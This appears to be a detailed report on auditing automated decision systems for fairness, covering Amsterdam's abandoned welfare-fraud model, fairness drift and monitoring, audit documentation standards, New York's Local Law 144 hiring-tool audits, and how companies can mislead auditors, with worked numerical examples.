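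Amsterdam's welfare fraud model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The label was whether an application had been "investigation worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

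The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, instead of comparing false positive rates. Lighthouse Reports published the first four rows below for the original model, and the accuracy figures are calculated from those rows.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
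| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 58% |

Accuracy differed by only two points between groups, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were far more likely to be flagged. A developer who reported worst-group accuracy would have missed the main problem.

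The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

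To correct the bias by nationality, the developers reweighted the training data. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and they did the reverse among applications that had not needed it. This weakened the link between nationality and the label. Western and non-Western applicants were then wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. But the gap between men and women remained, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap in the share of flags that were wrong.

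Before the pilot, the city stated in its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city also promised that an employee would check every flag and would receive training and instructions not to trust the model too much.

The city's Participation Council, a client council of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, had already advised the city to stop the experiment. It wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped some variables in response, including age, but went ahead. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off.

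In the summer of 2023 the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the journalists, it led to more investigations instead of fewer and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The bias had also reversed, so the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without.

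The city's more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' figures are more detailed, but they come from tests the city ran for them, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists sent the city code and received totals. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not exactly reproduce its own results.

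Chance could also explain some of the disagreement about bias. If the model wrongly flagged 9% of 800 men and 11% of 800 women, the women's rate would be 22% higher, but the two-point gap would have a margin of error of about three points. With more wrong flags, the same 22% gap would be stronger evidence of a real difference.

The laboratory tests had not predicted the rise in investigations or the reversal of the bias. Investigations probably rose because a cut-off that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher cut-off could have prevented the rise, but it would not necessarily have removed the reversal, which Lighthouse Reports found harder to explain.

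In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The team had wanted about another year to refine the model. The city council agreed with the decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Stopping was reasonable given what the city knew, but it sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. In a 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Gemeente Amsterdam announced a trial that would add random checks to suspicion-based ones to find out whether staff bias affects whom it investigates.

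### When the population changes

A decision process can become more or less fair without anyone changing the model. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded retraining or reform. Both rates roughly halved over the same period, which alone would have reduced the gap to a little over three points. The cause of the remaining decrease has not been established.

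Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, propose "Wasserstein audits", which estimate how large a fairness gap could become if the population changed slightly. Wasserstein distance measures how far one population's features would have to move to match another's. The audit considers every population within a chosen distance δ of the test data and certifies a limit ε:

largest gap over all populations within distance δ ≤ ε

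In the simplest version, each person's features can move by at most δ. The gap in selection rates widens most if everyone in group A who is within δ below the cut-off moves above it, and everyone in group B who is within δ above it moves below. Suppose the model selects 52% of group A and 50% of group B, and that 3% of group A are within δ below the cut-off and 4% of group B are within δ above it. The gap could then grow from 2 points to 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 points. The model would pass a ten-point limit but fail a five-point limit. The auditor also has to check the opposite shift, in favour of group B.

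With a large enough sample, this worst-case estimate is very likely to be at least as large as the true gap. Ehyaei and colleagues tested this on home-loan data by training 10,000 models on samples of 1,000 people each, and the estimate usually exceeded the true gap. Ordinary estimates of the gap varied widely from sample to sample.

The certificate assumes that each group's size and base rate stay fixed and that the labels are correct. It would therefore not have covered Amsterdam's move from training data in which most cases needed investigation to ordinary applicants, few of whom needed it. The auditor also has to choose δ without being able to tell from the test data how far next year's applicants will differ from this year's.

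A fairness gap can change while worst-group accuracy stays the same. Suppose Model 1, the earlier hiring model with 76% accuracy in group B, starts to advance 66% of that group's qualified applicants instead of 76%, and 14% of its unqualified ones instead of 24%. Its accuracy for group B is still 76%, but the group's selection rate has fallen from 50% to 40%. With group A's rate unchanged at 52%, the impact ratio has dropped from 0.96 to 0.77. Conversely, if accuracy falls by ten points in both groups, the accuracy gap stays the same even though both groups get worse service.

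### A monitoring plan

To detect such changes, an organisation needs a record of each case, including:

- when the data arrived and what was missing
- the version of every tool, the score and the cut-off
- the model's advice, the reviewer's decision and the reason for any override
- the final outcome and any appeal.

The organisation should store protected attributes in a separate file that reviewers cannot open. If it must later delete the attributes, the tables it keeps should cover each step of the decision process.

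Few developers seem to keep fairness records of this kind. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 public software projects that showed some concern for responsible AI. Only 118 of 5,733 calls to specialised libraries concerned fairness, and the developers did not log fairness measures. The AI Act will require providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, but as Galdón-Clavell notes, much of the necessary data belongs to the organisations that use the systems. Contracts should therefore specify who collects the data and who can see it.

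Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend an audit at least every quarter, and another after a vendor's update, a new cut-off or a marked change in applicants. A full audit every quarter would be expensive, so one option is to run routine checks and let their results trigger a full audit.

| Check | When | What triggers a new audit |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates by group at each step | Monthly | A result outside the agreed limit two months running |
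| Overrides by group, direction and reviewer | Monthly | Different treatment of people with similar scores |
| Error rates and minimum accuracy by group | Quarterly, once outcomes are known | A missed limit |
| Mix of applicants, base rates and missing data | Quarterly | A population unlike the one in the tests |
| A fixed set of test cases | After any change to a tool or cut-off | Changed decisions that affect groups unequally |
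| Complaints and appeals | On arrival, with a quarterly review | A pattern, or one serious case that the log supports |

An employer with 50 applicants a quarter would mostly be measuring chance, so it should combine data over longer periods. The quarterly error rates should also cover a random sample of people the model did not flag or advance, because otherwise nobody learns about the mistakes among them.

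Complaints can reveal faults that the other checks miss, but only if someone sorts them. Amsterdam's welfare department received 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023. It did not categorise them further, and only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their recorded subject. That number is a poor measure of how much discrimination occurred, since applicants rarely know how staff treated anyone else. Whoever handles a complaint should record the step it concerns, find the case in the log and compare it with similar cases from other groups. If the comparison confirms a fault, the organisation should suspend that step, use a manual process in the meantime and reconsider the people it has already rejected.

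## Reporting the audit and keeping it independent

An employer with good records can trace a complaint to one step in its hiring process, but a rejected applicant or a journalist usually sees only what the employer publishes. Documentation lets them check the choices behind the audit's numbers, such as whom the auditor tested, what counted as a correct prediction and which other models the developer tried.

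### Datasheets, model cards and audit trails

Three research proposals shaped current practice. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which the creators of a data set record why and how they collected it, whom it covers and which uses they advise against. Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards, which describe a finished model's intended uses and give its results for different groups. Raji and colleagues described an internal audit in which the team keeps documents from every stage of development, so that reviewers can trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

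In the example of the two hiring models, a datasheet would show that the labels are recruiters' judgments. A model card for Model 2 would give its 80% accuracy for both groups and, if thorough, its unequal selection rates. Only the internal audit trail would show that the developer already had Model 1 and gave it up. Outsiders seldom see such a trail, and they would not see the "bias profile" in the draft European standard either.

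Even a legal duty to document a system does not ensure that the documentation is complete. New York City requires some employers to publish audits of their hiring tools, including the date they first used the tool. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined 116 of these audits and could not find that date in 86%. They also could not tell which job the tool was for in 62%, or find the auditor's name in 3.4%, though the law does not explicitly require either detail.

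### Nine items to report with the results

Tomar proposes an Audit Disclosure Standard for audits that compare several ways of repairing a model and recommend one. It has nine fields.

| Field | What the auditor states | Mistake it helps readers avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidate set | Every method the auditor could have recommended, including near-duplicates | Mistaking a different shortlist for a real effect |
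| 2. Criterion and margin | The selection rule, the accuracy loss it allows and the tie-breaker | Reading a recommendation without its rule |
| 3. Equivalent candidates | Which methods gave identical predictions | Mistaking a new name for a new model |
| 4. Seed floor | How often the result changes when the auditor reruns the audit with complete data | Blaming missing data for ordinary variation |
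| 5. Available data | How many people's groups are known and unknown | Taking the coverage on trust |
| 6. Reason for missing data | Whether some groups have more missing data than others | Assuming the gaps are random |
| 7. Intersectional gaps | Gaps for combinations such as race and sex, beside those for each attribute | Overlooking harm behind an improvement for one attribute |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | The lowest accuracy among groups large enough to count, beside overall accuracy | Mistaking a loss for everyone for harm to one group |
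| 9. Worst-off group | Which group it is, and how often that changes in reruns | Treating a shifting result as stable |

Following the standard takes little extra work. For fields 1 to 3, auditors only write down decisions they have already made. For fields 4 to 6, they rerun the audit with a different seed and record how the labels went missing. For fields 7 to 9, they apply existing calculations to more groups. No field requires demographic data the organisation does not already hold.

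However, a single rerun is probably too few. Tomar could estimate how often recommendations change because the experiments covered hundreds of audits, but an employer has only one. If that audit's recommendation would change in half of all reruns, one rerun has a 50% chance of missing the problem, while five reruns would all miss it only about 3% of the time.

Tomar knows of no existing standard that covers fields 3, 4 or 9, and argues that New York's law already largely covers 5, 7 and 8. This overstates the law's coverage of field 8, since the law doesn't require any accuracy figure. The nine fields leave out whether the label is sound, who chose the test sample and who paid the auditor. Tomar hasn't tried the proposed standard with regulators or other likely readers, so its usefulness to them is unknown.

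### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 builds its required audit around one measure. Employers in the city may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law.

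If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then the impact ratios. If it gives scores, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish Model 2's ratio of 0.60 and comply fully with it, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

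The impact ratio therefore reveals the problem in Model 2 that worst-group accuracy missed, but it can be close to 1.0 even when a tool is much less accurate for one group. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and a tool advances exactly the qualified applicants in group A but advances each applicant in group B at random with a 50% chance. Both selection rates are about 50%, so the impact ratio is about 1.0, yet about half of B's qualified applicants are rejected. Worst-group accuracy would reveal this problem because it would be only about 50%.

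The scoring rate can also hide a gap at the cut-off an employer uses. If 500 of 1,000 applicants in each group score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 are from group A and 60 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so the audits need not examine age, disability or pregnancy. Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. As a result, many audits give no ratio for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander applicants, or for American Indian and Alaska Native applicants.

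### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They analysed 116 audits from 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies although, according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

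About 75% of the reports used "historical data" from real applicants, and 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there is too little historical data. The researchers could not tell which kind the other 9% used. The quality of the test data varied widely. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which would give every group a similar scoring rate no matter how the real tool behaved. Another used test data that produced identical selection rates for every group.

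Historical data can mislead too, because the law lets auditors pool data from different employers and jobs. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, each with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Nine advance 40% of both groups, but the tenth sets a different threshold and advances 40% of group A and 16% of group B, a ratio of 0.40. The pooled ratio is 0.94, and the tenth employer could publish that figure as its own audit result. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Four employers' reports on HireVue's tools appeared to include results from the same analyses.

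Pooling different jobs can hide a gap in the same way. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier count of 386 ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about 56% of audits with 20 ratios each would include at least one low ratio. Readers should therefore look at which group has the low ratio and how many people it contains, instead of counting low ratios.

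Missing demographic data makes even the high ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had far more applicants with missing data than without. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds on the ratios by assuming that all the applicants with missing data belonged to a single group. Because the law does not require audits to report how many of these applicants the tool selected, the researchers had to consider every possibility from none to all.

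Suppose a tool selected 20 of a group's 40 known applicants, another 60 applicants gave no demographic details, and the highest selection rate of any group is 50%. The first group's true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, so its impact ratio could be as low as 0.40 instead of the reported 1.0. If the auditor also reports that the tool selected 30 of the 60 unknown applicants, the range narrows to between 29% and 71%. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report this number, which takes almost no extra work.

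Under the worst-case assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as known ones. Some of the published ratios therefore establish little, though neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools fail the four-fifths rule.

Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

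### Missing audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets one of these conditions. Two employers could use the same model, and only the one that gives it more weight would need an audit.

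An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, but it may also have no tool that requires an audit, be waiting for an auditor, or have put the report where nobody finds it. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a situation termed "null compliance" in the study.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. Publishing a low impact ratio could help someone bring a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost much more than the fine for not publishing. That fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If employers with good results are more willing to publish, the available audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

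Until recently, the city did little to find violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached DCWP. The agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

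DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and a research division. The new rules it describes concern fees and chatbots, not hiring audits. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Stronger enforcement should produce more audits, but they will still omit error rates unless the city requires them.

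### How a company can mislead an auditor

A company that chooses which records the auditor sees can influence the result. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sample can pass statistical tests of whether it represents the company's data and still make an unfair model look fair. Using larger samples and several different tests makes this harder, but some misleading samples still escaped detection in the paper's experiments. It is more reliable for the auditor to draw the sample, or at least to have access to the full data.

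A company can also test many models or data sets and report only the most favourable result. Gerchick and colleagues call this "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with researchers who run many statistical tests and publish the one that gave the result they wanted. Suppose a model really selects 40% of one group and 30% of another, an impact ratio of 0.75. In a test of 200 people per group, the model has about a 32% chance of scoring 0.8 or higher by luck. If the company runs five such tests on different people, it has about an 85% chance of getting at least one passing result.

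An honest search for less discriminatory alternatives also involves many models, but the developer discloses them all.

Finally, a company can change the model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far it could widen the gap in selection rates without changing any decision that the auditor had checked. However the auditor chooses the cases, the possible increase is at least

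(N − B) ÷ s

where N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number the auditor checks, and s is the size of the larger group. For Model 1, N is 980, made up of the 480 people it rejects from group A and the 500 it selects from group B. If the auditor checks 200 people, the company could still widen the gap by 78 percentage points. Checking more people reduces that figure, but it reaches zero only when the auditor checks all 980.

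The formula assumes that the company can change any decision without affecting the others. Ordinary models are less flexible, and Verma and colleagues found smaller gaps when they tested logistic regression and neural networks. In those experiments, checking cases close to the model's cut-off worked better than checking random ones. But they cite a proof that, for sufficiently flexible models, an auditor who sees only outputs cannot do better than random sampling.

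The proof also assumes that the auditor never returns. An auditor could keep a sealed copy of the approved model and later compare its decisions with the live model's. If a change affected 5% of applicants, a random check of 100 live cases would have a 99% chance of including at least one affected applicant. The company would need to notify the auditor of legitimate updates, and the auditor would have to take the live decisions from the company's systems without warning.

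### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor draws the sample | Favourable selection of cases | Faults in the underlying records | Access to personal data |
| The auditor registers a plan in advance | Choosing measures, groups or limits to fit the results | Private trial runs before registration | Delay, and plans that turn out to need changes |
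| Deeper access | Hidden candidates and gaps that nobody can explain | Changes after the audit | Trade secrets and staff time |
| Payment rules | Pressure to please the client | The company's control of its data | Someone has to collect the fees and assign auditors |
| A public archive | Quiet removal of old or bad results | Employers that deny the law covers them | Legal liability and privacy |

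For most audits, letting the auditor draw the sample seems the best first step, because no later analysis can fully correct for a misleading sample. Registering a plan also takes little effort. The auditor gives a regulator or another third party a dated plan listing the groups, measures, limits and rules for missing data, then explains any later change. To prevent private trial runs, the developer should also hand over its log of earlier tests.

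Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run whatever tests they like through an interface, without seeing the model's internal parameters. That would answer much of the trade-secret objection. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors who only want to measure gaps should first ask for more test cases, and request internal access only when they find gaps they cannot explain.

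Independence is harder to secure because the employer chooses and pays the auditor, even though Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the outcome. A firm that often reports bad news may lose clients, and an employer can consult several firms and keep the one whose methods suit it best. A fixed fee, paid before testing, removes the most direct pressure to report good results. Having a regulator assign auditors from a licensed list would protect independence more, but licensing could raise prices and leave small employers waiting for audits. A cheaper rule would require employers to disclose every auditor they hired, including any they dismissed before the audit was finished.

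Gerchick and colleagues found that companies often erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy. They recommend that employers submit each audit to the enforcement agency in a machine-readable format before using a tool, and that the agency keep every version on one public site.

Employers can fairly object to publishing audits, because an honest audit can provide evidence against them. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered protection from liability to employers who publish their results. DLA Piper suggests asking lawyers to review existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings confidential. That may help an employer fix problems early, but it doesn't help rejected applicants. Full immunity would be a poor solution, since applicants would lose evidence of discrimination.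 A short delay before publication might be a better compromise, giving the employer time to correct the fault and add an explanation of what it did.

Privacy is easier to handle because the archive needs only totals, not individual records. The auditor can combine very small groups if their totals might identify someone. The auditor should also keep the exact test cases secret while they are in use, because a developer who has them could adjust the model to pass.

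### A short model report

Suppose an employer asks an outside auditor to check whether Model 2 should replace Model 1. The accuracy, selection and error rates below come from the earlier example, and the other details are invented. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to advance a job applicant to interview |
| Auditor | An outside firm. The employer chose it and paid a fixed fee before testing. |
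| Sample | All 2,100 applications from January to June, which the auditor took directly from the employer's records: 1,000 from each group and 100 from people who did not state their group. The developer used none of them in training. |
| Label | A recruiter's verdict. The auditor had no separate measure of ability. |
| Limits, registered before testing | An impact ratio of at least 0.8 and a gap in true positive rates of at most five points |
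| Candidates | Models 1 and 2. The developer's log lists no others. |
| Impact ratio | Model 1: 0.96 (0.88 to 1.05). Model 2: 0.60 (0.54 to 0.66). |
| Gap in true positive rates | Model 1: 8 points (3 to 13). Model 2: 24 points (19 to 29). |
| Gap in false positive rates | Model 1: 4 points (−1 to 9). Model 2: 24 points (19 to 29). |
| Accuracy, groups A and B | Model 1: 82% and 76%. Model 2: 80% and 80%. Each figure has a margin of two to three points. |
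| Reruns | With ten new seeds, Model 2's impact ratio ranged from 0.56 to 0.67. Group A had the lowest accuracy four times and group B six times, so the auditor names neither as worst served. |
| Missing data | Model 2 advanced 45 of the 100 applicants whose group is unknown. Depending on their groups, its impact ratio is between 0.55 and 0.68. |
| Not tested | Combinations of group and sex, because the employer had no record of sex; recruiters' final decisions; job performance |
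| Finding | Model 2 misses both limits, although worst-group accuracy rose from 76% to 80%. Model 1 meets the limit for the impact ratio but not the one for true positive rates. |
| Response | The employer will not use Model 2. Its head of recruitment will publish the results of a search for alternatives by 1 March. |

None of these entries reveals the model's code or any applicant's record. A reader who prefers a ten-point limit on the gap in true positive rates can see that Model 1's measured gap is within that limit but the interval extends beyond it.
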